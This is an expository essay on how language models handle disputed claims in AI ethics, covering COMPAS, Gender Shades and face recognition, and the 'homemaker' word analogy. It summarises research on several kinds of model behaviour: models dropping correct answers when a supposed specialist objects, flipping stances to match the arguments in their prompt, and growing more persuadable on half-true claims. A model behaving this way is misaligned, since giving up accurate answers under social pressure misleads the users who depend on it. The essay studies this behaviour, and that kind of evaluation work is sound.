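Telling a model where the conflicts are seems to help more than general advice. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues used two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Four models answered with the help of search results, received a list of the conflicts in their answers, and answered again. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points. On questions where the method found a conflict, the models corrected 37% to 74% of their wrong answers and changed 2% to 4% of their right answers to wrong ones.

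In one of the spoiled answers, a model was asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. It first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. After the feedback, it switched to the popular claim that chewing gum is illegal, because several of the documents said so. The method gives every document equal weight, so it doesn't protect against an error that many pages repeat.

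### Deciding whether two findings conflict

Two findings can differ without contradicting each other. If a drug raises the level of a protein at one dose and lowers it at another, two experiments can report opposite effects and both be right. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica and Northpointe counted the same people but divided by different totals. A model that doesn't account for this will present the two results as contradictory and try to determine which is correct.

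*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tests a related skill with a puzzle. Twelve invented laboratories report results from biology experiments, but a copying accident has reversed some laboratories' records, so every increase appears as a decrease and vice versa. The model has to work out which laboratories' records are reversed.

The clues come from experiments that two laboratories both ran. If the two reports agree, either both laboratories' records are reversed or neither is. If they disagree, exactly one is. No solution fits every clue in a puzzle. For example, laboratory A might agree with B, and B with C, while A disagrees with C. The model therefore has to find the solution that fits the most clues.

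Each puzzle had 24 clues, 22 from shared experiments and two that accurately described one laboratory's records. One solution fitted 23 clues. Another fitted 22 but made the results look more like what a biologist would expect. No other solution fitted more than 21.

Zeevi and colleagues gave 48 such puzzles to two models and counted how often each found the solution with 23 clues:

| Form of the puzzle | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
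|---|---|---|
| Logical statements | 96% | 90% |
| Laboratory reports, with expected biology favouring the rival | 27% | 65% |
| Laboratory reports, with expected biology favouring neither | 79% | 77% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could usually solve the logic. When the same logic was presented as laboratory reports and the rival answer looked more natural, Claude Opus 5 chose that answer in 71% of the puzzles, compared with 2% when it didn't look more natural. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices shifted in the same direction, but the change was not statistically significant.

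Claude Opus 5 found the best-supported solution in 44% of the puzzles when the prompt asked it to put the evidence into a formal structure first. Adding a sentence saying that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment raised this to 92%. The same sentence did not help GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 88% without it and 85% with it.

Preferring the expected result can be reasonable. The two solutions differed by only one clue, and a biologist might well trust established biology over one odd report. Zeevi and colleagues do not argue that the solution with 23 clues is better science. The experiment shows that a model's expectations can override evidence that it is able to process correctly in another form.

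The popular account of COMPAS is an expectation of this sort. A model trained on many statements that the score is biased may interpret Northpointe's figures to fit that account or disregard them. If COMPAS resembles the puzzles, a sentence explaining that the two sides divided the same counts by different totals might prevent this, though nobody has tried it. The puzzles also have one best solution, whereas an answer about COMPAS has to treat both calculations as correct.

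### Disputed claims without hedging

A model often answers from memory, with no documents to compare. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) searched for subjects on which a model states disputed claims as plain fact. This was one of five tasks on which they tested a statistical method for finding patterns in a model's behaviour.

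Madras and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to test GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Gemini proposed a type of disputed claim and wrote questions about it, such as "Do seed oils cause systemic inflammation?" GPT-4o mini answered them, and a program checked whether each answer contained any hedging words. Gemini's task was to find types of claim on which more than 33% of the answers contained none. Madras and colleagues chose that threshold because they expect a well-calibrated model to hedge on at least 67% of contested topics.

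Gemini could send GPT-4o mini up to 600 questions in each run. With the new method, it found an average of about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up in a second check with 100 new questions. A simpler approach, prompting GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits, produced 7.5 supposed patterns per run, of which fewer than one held up. Another simpler approach, spreading the questions evenly over a fixed list of categories, produced none that held up. GPT-4o mini's overconfidence may therefore occur in fairly narrow topics, which a test of broad fields like "history" or "nutrition" would miss.

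Gemini easily found unhedged claims about disputed subjects in an old, small model, but because it was looking for them, these results don't measure how common such claims are. They also provide no direct evidence about current models.

Counting hedging words is also a poor way to judge an answer about COMPAS. A model could give the false positive rates, Northpointe's reply and the later correction without hedges like "may" or "possibly", because all three are matters of record. A program that counts hedges could mark that answer as overconfident, yet it would pass "COMPAS may be biased, although this is debated", which gives the reader almost no information.

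### Arguments that change a model's verdict

The COMPAS dispute is partly about whether unequal error rates make a score unfair, which is a question of values. If a user asks a model to settle it, the answer may depend on whose arguments are in the model's context.

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, measured this effect on 107 debated issues from ProCon, an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* website that collects arguments for and against. The issues range from gun control to whether golf is a sport. For each issue, they worded the question neutrally, offered two positions and asked the model to choose one. The prompt contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for each side. They tested five models on all 107 issues and another four on the ten issues that had divided the first five most.

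When given no arguments, the models often took firm positions. In 38.6% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the answers took the same side. Every model asked whether AI is beneficial for society answered yes every time.

Many of these positions changed in response to arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. Given only arguments in favour, it supported removal in 100% of its answers, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal in 97.2%. A single dissenting argument could also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B's answers about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, were all negative when it was given only arguments against the law. When Triedman and Shmatikov added one argument in favour, the share of negative answers fell to 6.7%.

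Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control in 83.3% of its answers when the prompt contained no arguments, but it never declined when the prompt contained arguments, even evenly balanced ones. This is a weakness in a model that is supposed to stay neutral on open moral questions, because any web search will present it with arguments.

Newer models have replaced all nine of these, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern. If the pattern still holds, a model that happens to retrieve Long's defence of calibration could call COMPAS fair, and one that retrieves ProPublica's story could call it biased. Because the test forces a choice between two positions, it cannot show whether a model would describe the disagreement well if free to answer in its own words. The test also leaves out disputes of fact, which the COMPAS case contains along with the kind it tests.

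Some evidence suggests that models are easier to persuade on half-true claims than on false ones. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale. Some of the claims were clearly false, some exaggerated a real effect, and some were reasonable but worded in absolute terms. Each model then wrote a counter-claim to its own position. Qi and Lerman attributed the counter-claim to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and presented it with one of four grades of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. The model then rated the original claim again.

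The score is the change in the rating divided by the product of the source level and the evidence level. A model that moves two points towards the counter-claim when both levels are 2 scores 2/(2 × 2) = 0.5. A high score means the model moves easily towards the counter-claim.

On clearly false claims, the models' average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.26. Depending on the model, scores were 0.06 to 0.24 higher on exaggerated claims and 0.12 to 0.46 higher on absolute claims. Qi and Lerman suggest that an absolute claim has an obvious moderate alternative.

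The popular versions of claims in AI ethics are mostly exaggerated or absolute but contain some truth, so models may give them up fairly readily when a user objects. This is desirable only if the objection is sound. The counter-claim always opposed the model's first position, so a model that had correctly rejected an exaggeration could still earn a high score by then accepting it. Twelve claims from one field is also a small sample.

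### False balance

A developer who wanted a model to acknowledge disagreement could overdo it and create false balance. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in news reports, traces false balance to journalists' honest wish to be fair. Interest groups have exploited that wish. A tobacco executive once described doubt as "the best means of competing with the body of fact".

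Tests that reward a model for noticing conflict can encourage false balance too. ConflictScore gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a reference work, so a single bad page can cause a well-supported claim to be labelled conflicted. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation. When they had one model rate the trustworthiness of the documents first, its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

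Users may also push a model towards false balance by expressing doubt, because models tend to agree with the people they are talking to. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested whether this happens with climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, using three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Cheon kept the questions the same but varied the user's attitude from neutral to concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Across 135,000 responses, Cheon counted phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides as equal.

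None of the three models gave more falsely balanced answers to sceptical users. On climate change, Llama's rate of phrases asserting the consensus almost tripled, from 0.066 with a neutral user to 0.185 with a strongly sceptical one, while its rates of hedging and false balance stayed flat. Qwen's answers asserted the consensus somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral's hardly changed. A merely concerned user had almost no effect on any of the three, so Llama was responding to the scepticism itself. An independent judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and found the one to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs.

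Cheon also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. He concludes that Mistral held steady largely because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt, which is not a reliable kind of steadiness.

Even Llama's good results had limits. Over five turns of increasingly conspiratorial talk about climate change, its statements of fact grew weaker while its rebuttals of myths grew stronger, so the average barely changed. On vaccines, its rebuttals of myths weakened slightly after a single sceptical message. A developer who tested only climate questions, one message at a time, would have missed both problems.

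This study bears more on the tank detector than on COMPAS. When a question is settled, a user's doubt doesn't change the right answer, so it is good for a model to assert it firmly. But a user who doubts the popular version of COMPAS has good reason to. If a model responded by insisting more strongly that the algorithm is biased, its answer would get worse, and counting assertive phrases would not distinguish this from defending the evidence. Results from small 2024 models are also weak evidence about the large models most people now use.

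### Pressure from an expert

When specialists disagree, a user can always quote one against the model. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) tested how models respond to this kind of challenge. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and law, each with a passage containing the evidence. After a model answered, they either invited it to reflect, told it that another assistant disagreed, or told it that an assistant specialized in the field disagreed. The disagreeing assistant gave no reasons.

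All five models became less accurate when the specialist disagreed, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. GPT-4o mini abandoned 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist objected, compared with 10.0% when the objection was anonymous.

Models can lose accuracy in this way even if they are better at changing wrong answers than right ones. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model changes, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it changes. Since each question has only two possible answers, changing a wrong one always makes it right, and the change in accuracy is:

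(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*

Revising answers raises a model's accuracy only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is its initial accuracy, *b* is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and *h* is the share of its right answers that it makes wrong. A model that starts out more accurate therefore has to be more selective about which answers it changes. For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and then changes 10% of its right answers, it loses nine, so it has to correct all ten of its wrong answers to improve its accuracy.

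The word "specialized" was only part of the cause. It made four of the five models change their answers more often, but its own effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points for GPT-4o mini to a gain of 2.4 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For some models, disagreement lowered accuracy even without the label. When Tang and Lin had the anonymous assistant and the specialist give exactly the same short argument, the specialist label raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three commercial models and by an average of 2.0 points in four newer ones. One of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, was selective enough about changing its answer that disagreement from a specialist did not reduce its accuracy.

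Tang and Lin removed every question whose correct answer was "maybe", because they needed to know which changes were improvements. Their results therefore concern questions that the evidence settles, where if the model and the expert disagree, one of them must be wrong. In the COMPAS dispute, a user could cite a criminologist who says the score is equally reliable for both groups or a statistician who says its false positive rates are unequal, and both would be right about the figures. The model should then keep what it had already reported and add the expert's finding, a response that a yes-or-no test cannot record.

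## Gender Shades: a result about one task reported as a result about another

Gender Shades tested software that guesses a person's gender. The popular version applies the study's figures to facial recognition, claiming that it is wrong about a third of the time for dark-skinned women and almost never for white men. Experts who object to this version say that people cite the study against software it did not test, whereas in the COMPAS dispute both sides studied the same score.

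### What the study tested

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. Each system took a photograph of a face and labeled it male or female.

Gender Shades needed photographs of enough people in each group to compare them. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing collection and 86.2% of another, so the paper used a new collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection, or about 271 people.

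A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. They used skin type instead of race because skin colour varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries. They labelled gender by name, title and appearance.

All three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%. With only two labels, random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page gives 0.0% for Microsoft and 0.3% for IBM, so the 0.8% must be Face++'s. The largest gap between two groups in a single system was 34.4 percentage points. Blur and awkward angles cannot explain a gap of that size, because the subjects of the portraits faced the camera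 and held still.

### Guessing a gender and matching a face

A gender classifier needs one photograph. It finds the face, then uses a neural network trained on faces labelled male or female to pick whichever of those two built-in labels fits better.

Face recognition decides whether two photographs show the same person. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe how it works:

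1. The software finds the face in each photograph.
2. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers that relate to the person's identity. It has usually never seen either person before.
3. The software compares the two lists and gives a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold that the operator has set, the software reports a match.

A face recognition system can match photographs of two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). Raising the threshold for a match reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a single "error rate" means little.

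The consequences of an error depend on how the software is used. In one-to-one verification, such as unlocking a phone, a false negative is usually a nuisance that a second try fixes, while a false positive lets in a stranger. In a one-to-many search, the software compares a photograph with a database, and a false positive can put an innocent person under suspicion.

Large databases also turn tiny error rates into big ones. If each comparison has a probability *f* of a false match, and a search makes *N* independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false match is:

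1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

When the result is small, it is close to *N* × *f*. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never confuses a woman with a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database then has about an 18% chance of producing a false match, and a search for a man who is not in it has a 0.8% chance.

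The error rates in Gender Shades do not correspond to any part of this process. The portraits also could not have been used to measure false negatives in face recognition, because that requires at least two photographs of each person.

### How the headline changed the task

*The New York Times* reported the study under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". The headline names the wrong task and replaces skin type with race. It also doesn't fit all three systems, since Face++ made slightly fewer errors on darker-skinned men (0.7%) than on lighter-skinned men (0.8%).

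Other outlets also reported the gender classification result as a result about face recognition. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2023) says that media coverage generally failed to distinguish between the two tasks. Grother and his co-authors complained in 2019 that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition. They recommended that anyone reporting bias name the kind of algorithm tested. The NIST guide, updated in December 2025, still lists confusing face "analysis" with "recognition" among the faults of press coverage.

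The paper's introduction makes the mistake easier. The title and abstract clearly say "gender classification", but on its first page Gender Shades warns that face recognition could lead to a false accusation of a crime, and says that police face recognition networks include at least 117 million Americans. It cites earlier research as evidence that such systems misidentify women and people of colour more often. A hurried reader could easily assume that the paper's new figures also measure misidentification.

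Even specialists who correct the headline can misattribute the numbers. Pangelinan and colleagues attribute the 0.8% and the 34.7% to the same classifier. The 34.4-point gap on the project page implies that these figures belong to two classifiers, because it fits only IBM's 34.7% and 0.3%.

### The evidence on face recognition itself

For the 2019 report, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, visa photographs, portraits of people applying for immigration benefits, and pictures taken at border crossings. The two kinds of error followed different patterns:

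| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between groups | Often a factor of 10 to more than 100 | Usually a factor of less than 3 |
| Origin or race | Highest for West African, East African and East Asian people in application portraits | Lowest for Black people in US mugshots, but higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean in border photographs |
| Sex | 2 to 5 times higher for women in most algorithms | Often higher for women, with many exceptions |

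These results support part of the popular version. Typical algorithms produced more false positives for women and for African people. But in mugshots, they missed fewer matches for Black people than for any other group. According to the report, that last result may reflect the time between photographs rather than race.

The causes also differ. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, and a camera that underexposes dark skin can increase them. False positives occur even with excellent portraits, and one possible cause is that a group was underrepresented in the training data. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which fits that explanation.

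News reports often say that darker skin itself causes the errors. Pangelinan and colleagues describe an experiment that tested this for false positives, using mugshots of African American men. Observers rated the skin tone in pairs of photographs that the software was likely to match wrongly, and in pairs with ordinary similarity scores. If dark skin caused false matches, the first set should have contained more of the darkest tones. The ratings were nearly the same in both sets, and a second experiment with colour-corrected photographs gave the same result. The experiments covered only men from one group, so they do not rule out an effect elsewhere, but the claim needs more evidence.

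The best algorithms did much better than typical ones. In one-to-many searches, Grother and colleagues could not detect a difference in false positives between groups for some highly accurate algorithms. They named six developers of such algorithms, including Idemia and NEC. Search software can compare a score with the other scores in the database before it reports a match, which one-to-one software cannot do.

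More recent NIST results show the same spread. One algorithm in the December 2025 guide had about 200 times as many false positives in searches for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. Part of that gap arose because the test database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match. NIST suggests a rough correction, dividing by the number of people in each group, which reduces the factor to about 60. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

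In his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Grother reported large and lasting gains in accuracy but still listed demographics among the caveats. In one example, a threshold set for one false positive in 500 searches produced one in 16 in searches for East Asian women. A current answer therefore has to specify the algorithm, because an average across algorithms would not describe any one of them well.

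### Whether the two kinds of error coincide

A photograph that causes an error in gender classification might also cause one in face matching, even though the tasks differ. Qiu, Albiero and colleagues tested this in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021). They ran three gender classifiers and two face matchers on about 127,000 mugshot-style photographs of 26,401 African American and white men and women.

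When the classifier got the gender wrong in one of two photographs of different people, the matcher tended to give the pair a lower similarity score, which made a false positive less likely. This is plausibly because the two faces looked less alike in the features that suggest gender. When the classifier was wrong about both photographs, the scores were higher than usual, but those pairs were rare.

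People whose gender the classifier got right in some photographs and wrong in others had lower similarity scores between their own photographs, and so more false negatives. Errors in gender classification and face recognition are connected, but misclassifying someone's gender usually makes false positives less likely, and those are the errors that put innocent people on a list of suspects. Because this finding is about individual photographs within each group, it does not contradict NIST's finding that false positives are more common in some groups than in others.

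Qiu and colleagues also tested the classifiers on the Gender Shades portraits. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women was 4.1%, well below the lowest rate for that group in the original study. The researchers warn that developers may have used the portraits for training since 2018. Their own classifier, which they had not trained on the portraits, misclassified 19.6% of the darker-skinned women and 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men. The 2018 figures are therefore out of date for at least one product, but a similar gap can still appear in a new system.

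### What the result means for policing

Defenders of face recognition can fairly object that police search software does not guess anyone's gender, so Gender Shades cannot show how often the police get a false match. Some also argue that the problem is largely solved. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, says that NIST's data show "vanishingly small differences" between groups in the best algorithms. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* adds that the best-known US government applications already use some of the top-performing algorithms.

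Buolamwini and Gebru's paper gives some support for extending its concern about bias to face recognition. Face recognition software also learns from labelled photographs, and one of the two collections they found to contain mostly lighter-skinned people was a government benchmark for face recognition. They also cite an investigation of 100 police departments that found the use of face recognition was largely unregulated and called for tests of its accuracy across racial groups. When NIST's 2019 report came out, Buolamwini called it "a comprehensive rebuttal" to vendors who said that bias was not an issue or had been overcome, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*.

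The critics are right that Gender Shades did not test face recognition, and similar training was only a reason to test it. But NIST later ran that test and found large demographic differences in most algorithms, so the concern about policing no longer depends on Gender Shades.

The argument from the best algorithms also has limits. It applies only to people whose police force uses one of them, and Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. NIST's 2019 test excluded surveillance video and photographs from the internet.

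Neither side's figures translate directly into wrongful arrests. Police investigators have often used software without a threshold, so every search returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50. If the person they want is not in the database, all 50 are wrong, whatever group that person belongs to. Group differences in the algorithm's false positive rate then have no effect, and the outcome depends on the people who compare the photographs and check the other evidence. Grother's talk includes two cases, in Michigan and New Jersey, where police arrested the wrong man after a search.

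### How models widen a finding

"Facial recognition is less accurate for dark-skinned women" is a generic, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". It presents a result about three products as a claim about a technology. A language model that often uses such sentences will tend to omit a study's scope even when it has interpreted the study correctly.

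In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models judge generics. They wrote three versions of each of 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine: a generic ("statins reduce the risk…"), one in the past tense, and one with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They showed them to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The people and models used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was.

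For generics, the ratings differed from those of laypeople by these amounts, after statistical adjustment:

| | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

The psychologists were more cautious than laypeople, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek were less cautious. The past tense, which ties a result to the study that produced it, widened the gap. Compared with its effect on laypeople, it lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely a conclusion applied by a further 0.49 points, but raised ChatGPT-5's by 0.20 and DeepSeek's by 0.28. Writing "the systems misclassified" instead of "facial recognition misclassifies" may therefore limit a claim less for these models than for a specialist.

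Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result of medium size. Of the people, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it sounded confident and was easy to understand. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time.

Rating a sentence is a different task from writing one, so an earlier study of model-written summaries is closer evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that models summarizing scientific texts replaced qualified claims with generics. The ratings suggest that models do this because they associate generics with broader and stronger evidence. Neither finding covers the whole problem with Gender Shades. A model could avoid the generic by writing that "three facial recognition systems misclassified darker-skinned women in a 2018 study"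 and still name the wrong task.

### What a model could answer

To meet the four-part standard, an answer has to name the task and then give the separate evidence on face recognition. For example:

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries. The systems misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The study did not test face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. NIST tested that in 2019 and found that many algorithms falsely matched people in some groups 10 to 100 times as often as in others, with higher rates for women and for people from Africa and East Asia. Rates of missed matches differed much less between groups, and a few of the best search algorithms had no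 detectable gap in false matches. NIST's more recent results still include algorithms with large gaps. How often such errors lead to wrongful arrests depends on the software the police use and how carefully they check its results.

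## "Man is to programmer as woman is to homemaker": a result weakened by later criticism

In the popular version of the word analogy result, researchers asked an AI system "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", and it answered "homemaker" because it had learned sexism from the news articles it was trained on. Critics object to the procedure that produced the analogy, whereas critics of the popular version of Gender Shades accept that study's figures and object to how people apply them.

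### How a program solves an analogy

The system was a word embedding, a table that gives each word a list of numbers called a vector. A program computes the numbers from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. This embedding came from Google News articles and has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases.

The usual measure of similarity between two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

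To solve "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", a program calculates *b* − *a* + *c* and looks for the word whose vector is most similar to the result. In the standard example, it takes the vector for "king", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and finds "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues reported in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that the same arithmetic turns "computer programmer" into "homemaker".

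### What the 2016 paper showed

The title analogy was only an illustration. For their main test of analogies, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a program to find word pairs that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". Ten American crowd workers then judged each of the top 150 pairs. For 29 pairs, such as sewing and carpentry or nurse and surgeon, at least five workers said the pair reflected a gender stereotype. At least five judged the analogy appropriate for 72 pairs, such as queen and king.

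The paper also measured where occupation names fall on a line from "she" to "he", which doesn't require solving any analogies. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were nearest the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" nearest the "he" end. These positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is. They also correlated at 0.81 with the positions in a second embedding, made from web pages with a different algorithm, so the pattern was not limited to Google News.

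Finally, the paper proposed a repair called debiasing, which finds the direction in the embedding that best separates female from male words and removes that component from the vector of every word that should be gender-neutral. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing and 6% after.

### The rule against repeating a word

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) pointed out that the usual programs for solving analogies cannot return a word from the question. They cannot answer "doctor" to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", even if the embedding is unbiased.

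The rule matters because the forbidden word would often win. When all vectors have the same length, finding the word nearest to "doctor" − "he" + "she" amounts to finding the word X with the highest value of:

sim(X, doctor) + sim(X, she) − sim(X, he)

Here "sim" is the cosine similarity. The word "doctor" has a large advantage because its similarity to itself is 1. With invented figures, the competition might look like this:

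| X | sim(X, doctor) | sim(X, she) | sim(X, he) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| nurse | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

In this example, "doctor" leans slightly towards "he" and "nurse" leans towards "she", but "doctor" still scores highest. For "nurse" to score higher, it would have to lean towards "she" by over 0.40 more than "doctor" does, and the difference is only 0.25. If the program excludes "doctor", "nurse" scores highest.

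Nissim and colleagues ran the real puzzles on the Google News embedding with and without the rule:

| Question | Answer with the rule | Answer without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| He is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

Bolukbasi and colleagues disclosed the rule in an appendix, which explains that the standard method excludes words already in the question because the nearest word is often one of them. But someone who comes across the analogy in a lecture or a news article would have no reason to suspect the rule exists.

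The right-hand column also doesn't show that the embedding is unbiased. Without the rule, the program tends to complete "man is to king as woman is to" with "king" as well, and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies with known answers falls from 74% to 21%. A method that repeats a word from the question so often would probably return "doctor" from a fairly biased embedding too. Neither version of the puzzle is a good test, because the rule makes the unbiased answer impossible and dropping it makes that answer too easy to get.

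The 2016 paper's search for word pairs has a related problem, which is that it almost never returns a pair made of the same word twice. It looks for two words whose difference points in the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he". A pair made of "doctor" twice has no difference, so it scores zero. With this method, "he is to doctor as she is to" gives "nurse" even after Nissim and colleagues remove the restrictions.

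### Other choices that change the answer

An analogy also depends on settings that readers seldom see, such as the number of terms searched. With the original settings, which limited the search to the 50,000 most frequent terms, the method completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "midwife". With 10,000 terms it gives "nurse", and with 100,000 it gives "gynecologist", which is number 51,839 by frequency. "Computer programmer" is number 57,255, so the term in the paper's title was missing from the list used for its main experiments. The title analogy came from the standard formula instead.

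The relation in the question can also be unclear. Several of the top ten answers to "man is to doctor as woman is to" are professions whose patients are women, such as obstetrician. The program may be matching doctors to patients, as it does when "dog" replaces "woman" and it answers "veterinarian".

People also choose which questions to ask and which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and others that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally asked the question the wrong way round and had actually found "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", the opposite of the bias they reported. They corrected the mistake in later versions, but it shows how easily someone who expects bias can find it in a list of candidate answers.

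In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) make a different criticism of the title analogy, attributing it to the similarity of the words rather than to bias in society. Under the formula, a word can score well by resembling "computer programmer" even if it is only slightly closer to "woman" than to "man".

### What survives

Nissim and colleagues repeatedly say that embeddings contain human biases, but they object to using analogies to measure those biases. The journal version, *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (2020), calls analogies "not an accurate tool" for this purpose.

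Neither the evidence from occupations nor a 2017 test by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan depends on the rule. That test found bias in every scenario it covered, according to the summary in *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026). Zhang and colleagues raise another objection to the occupation scores. They found that measures built on pairs such as "she" and "he" are not robust and miss common kinds of bias. This is a good reason to distrust a single word's exact score, but a weaker reason to doubt the broad pattern, which appeared in two embeddings and matched people's ratings moderately well.

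Analogies can also make an embedding look less biased than it is. A 2019 paper by Gonen and Goldberg found that words still cluster by gender after debiasing, according to the summary in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025). The drop in stereotyped analogies from 19% to 6% therefore overstates how much bias the 2016 debiasing method removed.

Researchers continue to use the analogies. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) takes its word list from the 2016 paper and presents "she is to sewing as he is to carpentry" as a reflection of stereotypes in the training text. Reusing the word list is harmless, and crowd workers did judge that pair to be stereotyped. But a student who knew the analogies only from such a description would not learn that anyone had criticised the method.

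A short answer that includes the criticism might read as follows:

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that a word embedding made from Google News completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Malvina Nissim and colleagues later showed that the program could not return any word in the question, and that without this rule it returns "computer programmer". This does not show that the embedding is unbiased, because without the rule the program also gets most ordinary analogies wrong. The analogy is weak evidence of gender stereotypes in word embeddings. Other measures provide better evidence, although researchers disagree about how to measure these stereotypes.

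### Whether models know about retractions

To give that answer from memory, a model must have learned the criticism and connected it with the original claim. A related test is whether models can identify articles that journals have retracted, or formally withdrawn.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open-weight models offline, without web search. The test used 161 articles that had attracted wide attention online and that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Thelwall gave each model an article's title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no in 82% of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84% and DeepSeek R1 in 88%.

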